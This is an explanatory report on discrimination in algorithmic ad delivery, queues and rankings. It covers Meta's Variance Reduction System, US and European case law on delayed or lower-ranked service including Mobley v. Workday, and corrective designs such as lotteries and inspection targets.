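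Matching two users is hard because their feeds depend on years of different activity, so researchers match adverts instead. They run two adverts at the same time with the same target audience and budget, and compare who sees each one. Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues introduced this method in 2019. Even with neutral targeting, Facebook showed job and housing adverts to audiences skewed by sex and race. In one variation, the researchers made the pictures almost transparent, so that software could still read them but people couldn't. The skew remained, which suggests that it came from Facebook's automatic reading of the picture rather than from users' reactions to it.

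In 2021 Imana, Aleksandra Korolova and John Heidemann tested whether differences in qualifications could explain why job ads reach men and women unequally. They paired ads for jobs with similar requirements, such as delivery driving for two companies, one of which employed more men. Facebook still skewed delivery by sex in a way that qualifications could not explain. The researchers found no such skew on LinkedIn.

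Meta doesn't report the race of the people who see an advert, so researchers in these studies work it out from location. For example, they can use public voter records to upload a list of black voters from one area and white voters from another, then infer the viewers' race from where they live.

### What Meta agreed to change

In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta, alleging that its housing adverts discriminated by race, sex and other protected traits. The two sides settled within a week. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta paid $115,054, the maximum penalty, and dropped a tool for finding users similar to an advertiser's existing customers. It also agreed not to offer housing advertisers targeting options that describe or relate to protected traits, and to build a *Variance Reduction System* (VRS) that would change who sees housing adverts.

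The VRS compares each group's share of all the adverts that the target audience saw in the past 30 days with its share of the showings of one particular advert. Meta adds up the differences across groups and halves the total. If women account for 55% of all the adverts seen but 40% of the showings of this one, the differences are 15 points for women and 15 for men. The variance is therefore 15%, which is the share of showings that would have to move from men to women to remove the gap. When the variance is too high, the VRS raises or lowers the advertiser's bids for particular users.

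The agreement required 91.7% of housing adverts with at least 1,000 showings to have a variance by sex of no more than 10%, and 81% to meet the same limit for race. Meta estimates race from surnames and zip codes. Guidehouse, the outside reviewer, confirmed that Meta met these targets from May to August 2024, but it worked from figures that Meta supplied, and Meta paid for the review.

Imana and colleagues tested the system independently. They ran 36 pairs of identical adverts, declaring one copy in each pair as a housing advert to switch the VRS on. Each copy ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20. None of the adverts was really about housing, because Meta requires advertisers to declare real housing adverts. The two copies went to separate audiences so that they wouldn't compete with each other. They could still face different rival adverts, so the researchers repeated each test on three audiences.

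| Result | Without the VRS | With the VRS |
|---|---|---|
| Tests with a variance by race above 10% | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Average number of people reached | comparison | 9.8% fewer |
| Average cost of reaching 1,000 people | comparison | 12% higher |

The VRS did what the settlement required, but people didn't necessarily see more opportunities. The researchers tested an advert for a hair product, which they expected Facebook to show mainly to black women. In four of the six tests, the advert reached fewer people in both of the groups compared.

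The targets also count showings and ignore how many people saw them. An advert that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times has a variance of zero. Because each advert counts equally, Meta could meet the 81% target while exempting the largest 19% of adverts. In a sample of 32,867 political adverts, which Imana and colleagues used as a stand-in, the largest 19% received 79% of all showings. Imana and colleagues show only that the agreement would have allowed this, not that Meta did it.

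Meta announced in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023) that it had extended the VRS to job and credit adverts in the United States in 2023. The settlement didn't require this, and the effect looks weaker than for housing adverts. When Imana and colleagues declared the hair advert as housing, about 43% to 44% of its viewers were black. The share was 55% to 60% when they declared it as a job or credit advert, closer to the 60% to 65% they saw without the VRS.

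Court oversight ended on 27 June 2026. Shortly before that, according to Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, advertisers of housing, jobs and financial products still couldn't choose users by sex or zip code, and generally couldn't choose them by age. A copy of Meta's help page that ConductAtlas (2026) saved in September shows that the special categories outlasted the agreement. These pages cover only what advertisers can select. It is uncertain whether Meta still runs the VRS now that the agreement no longer requires it.

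### Rulings on job and college adverts

In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Facebook had indirectly discriminated by sex in showing job adverts to Dutch users. Dotto, reporting for CNN, writes that Facebook showed "typically female professions" mainly to women, and that the Institute thought Meta should have monitored its algorithm and corrected it. The evidence came from tests that Global Witness, a campaign group, ran without access to Facebook's software. According to Prakken d'Oliveira, a law firm, the Institute treated the display of job adverts as a service under Dutch equality law and found that the tests were enough to raise a presumption of discrimination.

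France's rights watchdog, the Défenseur des Droits, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025 (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025). It recommended that Meta make its job adverts non-discriminatory and gave the company three months to report what it had done. Meta said it disagreed with the decision and was considering its options, according to a longer version of the Reuters report on LexisNexis.

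A case in Washington, D.C. concerns education, which the VRS doesn't cover. The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, alleges that Meta disproportionately shows adverts for for-profit colleges to black users and adverts for public colleges to white users. In July 2025 the D.C. Superior Court refused to dismiss the claim. Its *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* takes the allegations as true, as courts do at this stage, so it doesn't establish whether the steering happened.

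### Bids, preferences and stereotypes

The main objection to these findings is that a skewed audience may have innocent causes. Other advertisers may bid more for women, so a job advert on a fixed budget reaches mostly men, or men may be more interested in the job. Meta says that people's interests and activity could affect which groups see an advert even without targeting by age, sex or zip code.

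Running adverts in pairs controls for rivals' bids. Suppose an advert for lorry drivers and one for nursery teachers run at the same time, with the same target audience and budget. If rivals' bids make women expensive to reach, both adverts will reach fewer women, and each might be seen by a group that is 60% male. If the group is 75% male for the lorry job and 45% male for the nursery job, rivals' bids can't easily explain the 30-point difference, which comes from how the platform treats the two adverts.

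Users' preferences are harder to separate from steering on Facebook than in housing tests, where the auditor gives both testers the same wishes. The cleanest experiment would show the lorry advert to 10,000 men and 10,000 women chosen at random, whatever the software predicts. If 200 men and 190 women clicked, the rates would be 2% and 1.9%. A prediction of 2% for men and 1% for women would then be a stereotype, and the skew it caused would not reflect what users want. An outside auditor can't override the predictions, so only the platform can run this experiment.

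Brookings' *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case* argues that Meta stereotypes users by race, sex and age. The 2019 test with transparent pictures supports this view, since users could not have been reacting to pictures they couldn't see. But the 2019 and 2021 studies can't measure how much of an ordinary skew comes from stereotypes rather than real differences in interest.

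Even a real difference in average interest between men and women doesn't justify hiding the advert from women. If 1% of 10,000 women would click on it, a system that shows it only to men leaves out 100 interested women. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, recommends that platforms ask users which opportunities they want to hear about instead of relying on the platforms' own estimates of relevance. A woman who wants to drive lorries could then say so, whatever the software predicts about women in general.

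## Discrimination law on slower, lower-ranked and steered service

In 1987 a federal judge in Brooklyn ruled that a landlord broke the law by making black applicants wait longer for apartments. Seven years later, a federal judge in New Orleans dismissed a black customer's complaint that a restaurant had served white customers before him, because the restaurant did eventually serve him. An auditor who measures a gap in waits, exposure or options therefore can't assume that a court would call it discrimination. That depends heavily on which statute applies and on whether anyone used race on purpose.

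### Ten times the wait for an apartment

Starrett City in Brooklyn had 5,881 apartments and received large federal and state subsidies. Its managers feared that white tenants would leave if the share of minority tenants rose, so they kept the apartments about 64% white, 22% black and 8% Hispanic. They used a separate waiting list for each race, and when tenants moved out, they replaced them with applicants of a similar race.

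In *United States v. Starrett City Associates* (1987), the Justice Department sued under the Fair Housing Act. The US District Court for the Eastern District of New York decided the case without a trial because the managers admitted what they did. The opinion gives the average waits in months.

| Apartment | White applicants | Black applicants | Hispanic applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bedroom | 4 | 11 | 5 |
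| Two bedrooms | 2 | 20 | 4 |
| Three bedrooms | 2 | 18 | 9.5 |

The judge also compared the waiting list with the tenants. Black applicants made up 53.7% of the list in October 1985, but black tenants held only 20.8% of the apartments in January 1984. White applicants made up 21.9% of the list, and white tenants held 64.7% of the apartments.

By Little's law, a group's average wait is the number of its members on the waiting list divided by the number who get an apartment each month. If tenants of every race moved out at the same rate, each group received new apartments in proportion to those it already held. Black applicants would then have waited (53.7 / 20.8) ÷ (21.9 / 64.7), or about 7.6 times as long as white applicants. The recorded ratios are 2.75 for one-bedroom apartments, 10 for two-bedroom and 9 for three-bedroom. An auditor could have found this gap by counting applicants and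 tenants by race, without knowing when anyone applied or moved in.

The government treated the longer wait as a harm in itself, under the Act's ban on discrimination in the "terms, conditions, or privileges" of renting. It used other clauses to challenge the holding back of apartments for white applicants and the letters telling people that nothing was available. The judge relied partly on an earlier ruling against a New York housing quota. That ruling found it enough that the quota kept a family out of an apartment "at least for a time".

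The managers argued that they wanted an integrated complex and had no hostility to black applicants. The judge believed them but still ruled against them, writing that unequal treatment breaks the Act "whatever its motivation". The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, agreed two to one in *United States v. Starrett City Associates* (1988). In dissent, Judge Jon Newman wrote that Starrett City had barred nobody because of race and that minority applicants only stayed on the list longer. He thought Congress had passed the Act to end segregation and never meant it to stop landlords from preventing segregation.

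Software that kept a separate queue for each race would break the Act for the same reason. The case gives weaker support to a complaint about software that doesn't use race. The managers admitted their rule, so nobody had to work out what caused the gap in waiting times. With software that doesn't use race, the same table of waits would show the harm but not its cause. The Second Circuit did say that the Act also covers practices that fall more heavily on minorities, even without intent. But it repeated another court's warning that not every temporary denial of low-income public housing qualifies.

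### Served late, but served

Two federal laws deal with restaurants and shops. Section 1981, from the Civil Rights Act of 1866, gives everyone the same right as white citizens to make and enforce contracts. Title II of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 entitles everyone to "full and equal enjoyment" of restaurants, hotels and similar places.

Earl Robertson alleged that he was first in line at a Burger King in New Orleans one morning in August 1993 when the employee stopped serving him to wait on several white men behind him. He said the assistant manager prepared his order after he protested. In *Robertson v. Burger King, Inc* (1994), the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana dismissed his claims under both laws. The judge reasoned that Robertson had entered, ordered and eaten, and that "his service was merely slow".

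Robertson's case was weak for reasons unrelated to delay. He had no lawyer and did not reply to the motion to dismiss. The judge noted that Robertson had not said whether the men served before him had ordered the same food, so they could have been served first because their order was quicker to prepare. But the judge went further and treated slow service in a fast-food restaurant as entirely outside civil rights law.

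Four years later, in *Bobbitt by Bobbitt v. Rage Inc* (1998), a court in North Carolina distinguished delay from a change in the terms of the deal. The case concerned two groups of customers at two Pizza Hut restaurants. The first group, 13 people in Cary, waited ten to twelve minutes for a table and another ten to fifteen without menus, while white customers who arrived later got their food. The court quoted the Burger King ruling and dismissed the group's section 1981 claim, but left open the possibility that worse service could support such a claim.

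The second group, in Hickory, waited 30 to 40 minutes for their food and saw a white teenager order and receive his. Then the manager brought in police officers, who told the group to pay in advance because three black teenagers had left without paying the day before. This claim survived because the manager had changed a term of the contract on the basis of race, and Congress had amended section 1981 in 1991 to protect the "benefits, privileges, terms, and conditions" of a contract.

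That wording is almost the same as the clause of the Fair Housing Act that covered the waits at Starrett City. The outcomes probably differed partly because waiting 20 months for a home is a much greater harm than waiting 15 minutes for a menu. Starrett City also applied a fixed rule, while each restaurant customer had to prove discrimination from a single visit.

Thomas (2021) criticizes these rulings in *The Customer Caste*, arguing that federal judges have wrongly narrowed both laws, partly by borrowing tests from employment cases and partly by requiring the loss of something like a formal contract. She finds that courts have let restaurants give customers worse service because of their race. The courts also haven't settled on one test. In a case about a delayed delivery and a $5 surcharge, a trial court noted that the Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama,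 had never set a test for section 1981 claims against businesses of this kind.

An outright refusal of service is still easier to challenge in court. In 2026 a federal judge in South Dakota let two black truck drivers pursue a section 1981 claim that a Denny's restaurant had refused to serve them, according to the law firm Buchalter's summary, *Whitfield v. Denny's* (2026).

These cases create two obstacles for claims about software that ranks customers in a call centre or delivery app. Section 1981 requires proof of intent, so a claim fails if a neutral formula caused the gap. Even if the software does use race, a court that follows the Burger King ruling may see only slow service. An auditor should therefore check whether the lower-ranked customers also lost something definite, such as a guaranteed response time, or had to pay a deposit that others did not. A customer whose contract promises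 a reply within an hour has a stronger claim than one who was promised nothing.

### Slower police response in Chicago

State law can be more helpful to plaintiffs. The Illinois Civil Rights Act of 2003, for example, forbids public bodies to use methods of administration that have a discriminatory effect by race, so plaintiffs need not prove intent. The Central Austin Neighborhood Association, from a mostly black area on Chicago's West Side, sued the city under this act over how it assigned police officers to districts, alleging that people in black and Hispanic neighbourhoods waited longer for officers after emergency calls.

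In *Central Austin Neighborhood Association v. City of Chicago* (2013), the Illinois Appellate Court held that courts can apply the Illinois Civil Rights Act to police deployment, reversing a trial judge who had dismissed the case as a political question. The ruling only allowed the case to go ahead and did not decide whether police responses were slower or how large a gap would break the law.

The complaint concerned only delay and the distribution of officers, so it is the closest American precedent for an audit of emergency dispatch software. A formula that assigns officers to districts or ranks calls seems to be a method of administration. The evidence would be a comparison of response times across districts for calls of the same urgency, along with proof that the formula caused the difference.

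### A low rank as a barrier to a job

Employment law has dealt with ranking people more directly. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), state employees had to pass a written test to become eligible for promotion to supervisor. The state then promoted people from the list of those who passed, and favoured black candidates enough to more than offset the disadvantage the test had caused them.

| Stage | Black candidates | White candidates |
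|---|---|---|
| Took the test | 48 | 259 |
| Passed | 26 (54%) | 206 (80%) |
| Promoted | 11 (23%) | 35 (14%) |

The pass rate for black candidates was 68% of the rate for white candidates, well below four-fifths. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that the final totals were not a defense for the test. Title VII, the employment part of the 1964 Act, protects each person's opportunity to compete, so a black employee who failed a biased test had a claim even though other black employees did well.

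The ruling fits a ranked list if a low place has the same effect as failing a test. In the hypothetical vacancy, the recruiter opened only the first 20 files, all from Group A, so 20th place was an unannounced pass mark. A claimant would need to prove that the recruiter stopped there. If the recruiter read all hundred files, the order might have influenced her, but it would not have excluded anyone.

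*Lewis v. City of Chicago* (2010) concerned a test that sorted firefighter applicants into bands and left those in the lower passing band waiting. More than 26,000 people took the exam in 1995. The city rated those who scored 89 or more "well qualified" and those who scored from 65 to 88 "qualified". It drew candidates at random from the top band, and repeated this ten more times over the next six years. It kept the qualified applicants on the list but told them that it was unlikely to call them. It turned to them only in the last round, when it ran out of well-qualified candidates.

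The city agreed that the cut-off of 89 had a severe disparate impact on black applicants. After a trial, the district court rejected the city's argument that the cut-off was necessary for the job. The Supreme Court case was about timing. Applicants must complain to the EEOC within 300 days, and the first complaint came more than 300 days after the city had sorted the scores. The justices held unanimously that each round of hiring from the list could be a new violation.

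An employer that uses a purchased tool to rank applicants every week may therefore face a new claim each time it uses the ranking, however long ago it approved the tool. This is a reason for auditors to record every use of a score, with its date and the rank at which selection stopped.

### Deliveroo's ranking of riders

An Italian court ruled on the order in which Deliveroo, a food delivery company, let its riders in Italy book shifts. Riders with the best scores could book through the app from 11am each Monday, others from 3pm and the rest from 5pm, by which time the good shifts had often gone. The score depended on how reliable a rider was and how often the rider worked at the busiest times. Riders who cancelled a shift at short notice lost points, whatever the reason.

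Three unions sued, and on 31 December 2020 the Bologna court ruled in their favour. It found that the scoring discriminated indirectly, because a rider who went on strike lost priority in the same way as one who simply failed to turn up. Deliveroo made exceptions for some injuries and for faults in the app, so it was able to take riders' reasons into account. The court ordered Deliveroo to pay the unions €50,000. The company had already dropped the system.

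Every rider could book eventually, so the harm was having to book later and choose from worse options. The court based its finding on how the rule worked, without statistics on how many strikers had lost shifts, and Deliveroo's failure to explain exactly how it calculated the scores counted against the company. Under European discrimination law, once a claimant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the company must disprove it, whereas in an American disparate-impact case the claimant must first prove the disparity.

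### Mobley v. Workday

The main American case testing these questions for AI has not yet been decided on its merits. Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 with a disability, sued the human resources software company Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and every employer turned him down. Some of the rejections came within hours, as Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*. The judge, Rita Lin, dismissed the claim that Workday meant to discriminate and let the disparate impact claim continue.

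Workday doesn't hire people on its customers' behalf, so Mobley first had to show that the law could apply to it. In July 2024 Lin accepted that Workday could be its customers' *agent*, meaning that they had handed it part of a job that employers traditionally do. Mobley alleged that its tools reject some applicants and recommend others. Lin contrasted this with an employer that uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by age and ignore the oldest. The company that makes the spreadsheet software takes no part in that decision and isn't liable for it.

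In May 2025 Lin let the age claim proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over, and had them notified so they could join. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people whose applications Workday's AI "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" without recommending them, provided the employer received the result or the software rejected them automatically. It excludes people whom the software sorted only by the employer's own criteria, for the same reason as in the spreadsheet example. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the standard of proof at this stage as a "low bar".

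The order is unusually helpful to people whom software has ranked low. Lin held that the injury is having to compete on unequal terms, and that losing the job is a separate matter. Applicants seeking a court order to stop the practice therefore do not have to show that they were qualified, or even that an employer rejected them. They must show only that the software put them at a disadvantage and that they intend to apply through it again. Their qualifications could still matter to a claim for money.

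Lin did not decide which results from one of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, count as a refusal to recommend an applicant. The tool compares a CV with a job posting and reports the match as strong, good, fair or low. She said that a low result could count, and told the two sides to work out the cutoff. An audit of the tool would have the same difficulty, because a recruiter with 60 "strong" applicants to read first may be as unlikely to reach a "good" one as a "low" one.

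In June 2026 Lin ruled that California's discrimination law can protect applicants in other states, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. According to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), she also allowed a claim that the software uses gaps in employment as a sign of disability to proceed. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had added it without following the proper procedure.

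The plaintiffs suing Workday have had trouble getting evidence. Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*, reports that the court refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because the customers own the data and keep it in accounts that Workday may not freely open. The plaintiffs also can't get Workday's bias tests of Candidate Skills Match, because Workday's lawyers selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Strydom concludes that employers can't rely on a supplier's tests to defend themselves, and should record which features they switched on and why.

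Workday based its latest arguments on these gaps. On 10 November 2026 it opposed a class action over race, sex, age and disability, and asked Judge Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of those people. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data does not include ages, and declined to give an opinion on causes.

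Workday adds that the plaintiffs describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This comparison would miss a good deal of harm, because most applications end without an offer whether or not software ranks them. Employers using Workday received more than 356 million applications in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications, according to figures that Columbus' BIN 1230 attributes to a Workday witness. A better test would compare how often recruiters opened older applicants' files, or invited them to interview, with the features on and off.

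Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the age group, its members would have to sue one by one, as Mills (2026) explains in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. Few people could afford to sue alone over a job they might not have got anyway.

### Steering and the right to a true answer

The leading American case on steering began with a matched-pair test. In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), a black tester and white testers asked the same company about apartments near Richmond, Virginia, on four days in 1978. Each time, the company told the black tester that nothing was available and the white testers that there were vacancies. It told a black man who was actually looking for a home that the mostly white complex was full but the integrated one next door had room.

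The Fair Housing Act forbids telling "any person", because of race, that a home is unavailable when it is available. The Supreme Court held that a black tester who was falsely told that no apartment was available could sue, even though she never wanted the apartment, because the false answer was an injury in itself. A white tester could not sue on this ground because he had been told the truth. The Court decided only who could sue, and left the question of whether the company had broken the Act for trial.

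A chatbot that tells a black user that a building is full, and a white user that it has vacancies, would fit this case closely. Most steering by software is less direct. If a chatbot suggests five neighbourhoods, its answer contains no false statement about the ones it leaves out, so a claimant would probably have to rely on the Act's wider ban on making homes "otherwise unavailable" because of race. Courts and HUD's rules have long applied that ban to estate agents who steer.

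In *Vargas v. Facebook* (2023), Rosemarie Vargas, who is Hispanic, said that when she and a white friend searched for housing on Facebook using the same criteria, the friend saw more advertisements in the areas Vargas wanted. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, treated not being shown the advertisements as a real injury and let her case go ahead, even though a single search is weak statistical evidence.

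### What remains of disparate impact

Almost any complaint about neutral software relies on disparate impact, and the federal government has largely stopped enforcing it. Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025, told every agency to give disparate-impact cases lower priority. The agencies have gone further, but they can't repeal the statutes.

| Area | What federal agencies have done | What claimants still have |
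|---|---|---|
| Employment | The EEOC told staff in September 2025 to close complaints that rest on disparate impact | Congress wrote the test into Title VII in 1991, and applicants can sue |
| Housing | HUD moved in January 2026 to delete its disparate-impact rule | The Supreme Court recognised these claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015 |
| Credit | The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau moved in November 2025 to take disparate impact out of its lending rules | The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers disparate impact |
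| Services that receive federal money, such as hospitals | The Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rule in December 2025 | Individuals can sue over deliberate discrimination, but since 2001 not over impact alone |

Of the three main areas, the law is therefore least certain in credit, where software may steer a borrower to a more expensive loan. In employment the written law has not changed, but applicants have lost an investigator that could demand records from an employer. The EEOC had supported Mobley's case against Workday. If a court agreed with the Justice Department's June 2026 opinion, the statute itself would be at risk.

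Several states have moved in the opposite direction. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in recruitment, hiring or promotion, and from using zip codes as a stand-in for race. California's rules of October 2025 apply the state's employment law to automated systems, including those that screen CVs or direct job adverts to particular groups. New Jersey's rules of December 2025 cover housing, lending and public accommodations as well as jobs, so a customer there may be able to challenge slow service without proving intent. According to Mills, a Connecticut law in force since 1 October 2026 prevents employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim.

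### When a measured gap would support a claim

A disparate-impact case requires more than a gap in waits or exposure. Under the order in Mobley's case, a claimant must show a significant disparity, identify the specific practice at issue, and show a causal link between them. The Supreme Court was strict about causation in its 2015 housing decision, *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project*, which holds that a statistical gap alone is not enough. If the claimant shows all three, the defendant can still justify the practice, and the claimant can reply that a less harmful one would have worked as well.

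| What the auditor finds | Likely position in American law |
|---|---|
| The software uses race to set the order of a housing list | A strong claim, as at Starrett City. The waits show how much harm it did |
| A neutral rule makes one racial group wait longer for housing | A possible claim, if the auditor can show that the rule caused the gap |
| One group ranks lower and recruiters never open its files | A possible claim under Title VII, supported by *Teal* and *Lewis* |
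| One group ranks lower but recruiters read every file | A weak claim, unless the ranking also swayed their decisions |
| A neutral rule makes one group wait longer in a restaurant or call centre | No claim under section 1981, though some state laws may help |
| A neutral triage score makes one group wait longer in hospital | No clear federal claim for patients without proof of intent |
| A chatbot names worse areas when only the stated race changes | A possible claim of disparate treatment under the Fair Housing Act |

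In the invented housing office, Group B waited 40 days and Group A waited 10, and the software favoured files with a landlord's reference. The auditor can rerun the queue with the same files but without that rule. If the gap shrinks from 30 days to 4, the rule caused most of it. If it stays near 30, something else caused it, perhaps missing documents or which caseworker opened the file, and a claim against the software would probably fail.

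A discrimination complaint that names the wrong practice could lose even though the harm is real. If one group of patients waits longer than another in an emergency department, a gap that disappears among patients with the same urgency level points to the triage score as the cause, while a gap that remains within each level points to staff taking patients out of order.

Estimates of exposure are harder to use as evidence than recorded waits, because an opponent would attack the curve the auditor assumed. A log of the files that recruiters opened avoids this dispute, as does a band with a clear cut-off, such as the score of 89 in Chicago.

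A small gap can also weaken a claimant's case. With as many visits as the American study of queue jumping covered, a 5% gap can be statistically significant and still seem too minor to a judge. The ten-to-one ratio at Starrett City was too large for that objection.

### Changing the order by race

American law severely limits an operator's freedom to close a racial gap by moving people of the disadvantaged race up the list. These limits come partly from the same cases.

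The Second Circuit ruled against Starrett City's managers, who had used racial quotas to keep their housing complex integrated. The court did not rule out every use of race, but held that such a plan must be temporary, must end when it reaches a defined goal, and should generally respond to past discrimination or imbalance within the organisation itself. It was also more willing to accept measures that give minorities access than ceilings that keep them out. Starrett City's quotas failed on every point, since they had run for ten years, the managers expected to need them for at least fifteen more, and the burden fell on black and Hispanic applicants. *United States v. Starrett City Associates* (1989), a case note in the *Journal of Urban and Contemporary Law*, interprets the ruling as a three-part test. It also describes a Pennsylvania case in which the court struck down a quota because a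 single county-wide waiting list could have reduced segregation with less harm.

By that reasoning, a short-term scheme to help people whom the same landlord had earlier pushed back might once have been lawful, but it would be much riskier today. In 2023, in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious university admissions under both the Constitution and the law that covers recipients of federal money, which include most hospitals. Samorani and colleagues recommend setting clinic appointments to shorten the wait of whichever racial group would otherwise wait longest. A clinic that did this might have to defend the method under the same demanding test.

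Since 1991 Title VII has explicitly forbidden employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or to use different cut-offs, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. If a ranking tool counts as such a test, adding five points to every black applicant's score would be unlawful, even if the tool understated their ability by five points.

An employer can't safely throw out a ranking because of the race of the people at the top. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because too few black candidates had scored well enough. White and Hispanic firefighters who had done well sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them by five votes to four. It held that an employer may discard results for this reason only if it has strong evidence that using them would make it liable for disparate impact.

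The same opinion allows an employer to consider, before it gives a test, how to design one that is fair to people of every race. The timing of an audit therefore matters for ranking software. An employer that finds a biased question or a poor proxy for ability before it ranks anyone can change it for all applicants. Once applicants know their rankings, a change made because of the race of those at the top may itself be discrimination.

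## Choosing a correction and estimating its cost

An operator that finds a fault in an ordering system has to choose a repair that suits it. Adding staff shortens everyone's wait but doesn't correct a biased score. Correcting the score helps future applicants but doesn't make up for the two years someone may have lost because of the old one.

| What the audit found | Correction | Who or what bears the cost |
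|---|---|---|
| The score predicts the wrong thing | A score trained on a better measure of need | People whom the old score ranked too high |
| Tiny differences in score decide who waits | A lottery or rotation among people with close scores | People with slightly higher scores |
| One group has more of the very long waits | A response-time target or reserved capacity | People in the other group |
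| The gap widens at busy times | More capacity | The budget |
| An old rule has already delayed people | Restored waiting time | People who were ahead of them |

Unless the operator adds capacity, a correction usually moves some people down the order. The operator can estimate their loss in advance by replaying past arrivals and staffing under the new rule.

### Near-ties and busy queues

When a better score replaces one that predicts the wrong thing, such as cost in the American hospital study, the programme still has the same number of places, so sicker patients get places that would have gone to healthier ones.

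A lottery makes sense when scores are too close to separate people reliably. Suppose a charity has 10 places and 40 applicants, and its software predicts that each has between a 68% and a 72% chance of benefiting, with the predictions spread evenly. Choosing the ten highest scores, which average 71.5%, would help 7.15 people on average. A lottery among all 40, whose scores average 70%, would help 7. The lottery would therefore help at most 0.15 fewer people on average, and no fewer if the small differences in score are only noise. A group with 20 of the 40 applicants but only two of the top ten scores would get an average of five places in the lottery instead of two.

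A lottery among people with nearly tied scores can't help anyone who scores too low to be included. Where the same people appear on many lists, as in recruitment, they can take turns in first place instead.

In a busy queue, a small increase in capacity can reduce the gap in waiting times between groups by a much larger proportion. In the worked example with one server and a load of 0.9, Group B waited 35 minutes longer than Group A on average. If the server worked 12.5% faster, the load would fall to 0.8 and the gap to 11 minutes under the same priority rule. Serving everyone in arrival order would remove the gap, but urgent cases would wait much longer.

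### Targets and reserved places

New York City publishes a target of eight days for inspecting illegal damage to street trees. *Redesigning Service Level Agreements* (Liu and Garg, 2024) reports that the median wait for an inspection in 2019 was four days in Manhattan and 26 in Queens. Inspectors had reached 50% of Manhattan's reports and 73% of Queens's, so Manhattan's waits may have been shorter partly because more of its reports went uninspected. An agency that sets a target needs enough staff to meet it and a count of the cases that nobody inspects.

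The maximum-wait rule used with chest X-rays limits the damage to an individual from a wrong score. To correct harm to a group, an operator can reserve capacity for it or set a target for its results. *Outcome-Fair Restless Multi-Armed Bandits for Stochastic Deadline Scheduling* (Sharma and Meshram, 2026) compared these two group corrections in a simulated charging station for electric cars. Drivers in the disadvantaged group made up 30% of arrivals, needed more charging and had less time to spare.

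Reserving 30% of the chargers for these drivers worked less well than a target of fully charging half of their cars. The group made up 30% of arrivals but was set in the simulation to need about half of all the charging. A public service could make the same mistake if it reserved appointments by headcount for people who need longer ones because they use an interpreter.

With the target in place, the software kept a running tally for the group, which rose whenever fewer than half of its cars finished charging and fell when more did. The software added this tally to the priority of every car in the group that could still finish in time. The operator lost some profit, and lost the most when chargers were scarce. In a second simulation with 80 parking spaces, the loss was highest with 20 to 25 chargers and disappeared with 50.

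### Inspecting New York's trees

Liu and Garg studied whether New York's parks department could set targets that were both achievable and fair to all five boroughs. Residents report fallen branches, damaged trees and broken pavements, and inspectors visit sites to judge the risk. In 2019 the department received about 75,000 requests of the types studied and made about 48,000 inspections.

In their queueing model, each borough has a separate queue for each type of incident. The city has two levers: how many inspectors each borough gets, and what share of their time goes to each type. When one queue is empty, its inspectors help with the others. For a target that the city meets at least 90% of the time, the model gives:

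- target in days = 2.3 ÷ (inspections per day guaranteed to the queue − requests per day that the city accepts)

A queue with 10 requests a day and 12 guaranteed inspections can have a target of about 1.2 days. With 10.5 inspections, the target is 4.6 days. The target depends only on spare capacity, meaning the inspections beyond the number of requests, and the city has a fixed amount of it to divide among all the queues.

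Suppose there are two boroughs and one type of incident. One borough gets nine requests a day and the other gets one. Liu and Garg's formulas give these targets, in days.

| Spare inspections a day | Aim | Busy borough | Quiet borough | Average per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Lowest average | 1.5 | 4.6 | 1.8 |
| 2 | Equal targets | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 4 | Lowest average | 0.8 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
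| 4 | Equal targets | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Minimising the average means favouring the busy borough, because each spare inspection there helps nine times as many requests. Making the boroughs equal adds about half a day to the average when spare capacity is scarce, and about a quarter of a day when it doubles. It would add nothing if both boroughs had five requests a day. The model therefore predicts a large trade-off when boroughs differ a lot in the number or seriousness of their incidents and the city has little spare capacity. Liu and Garg expected both conditions to hold in New York.

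To test this, they replayed the requests of 2019 with the number of inspections the city had made each day, and a search program tried thousands of policies. These policies could also drop old requests, because the city can't inspect everything. The cost of each request was its delay multiplied by a weight from 4 for pruning to 10 for hazards. Uninspected requests counted as delayed by 100 days. They measured inequality as the difference between the boroughs with the highest and lowest cost per request, added up over all types of incident.

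In the table, a value of 1 would mean the same result as the city's actual inspections, and lower values are better. Liu and Garg chose all three policies using only the 2019 data.

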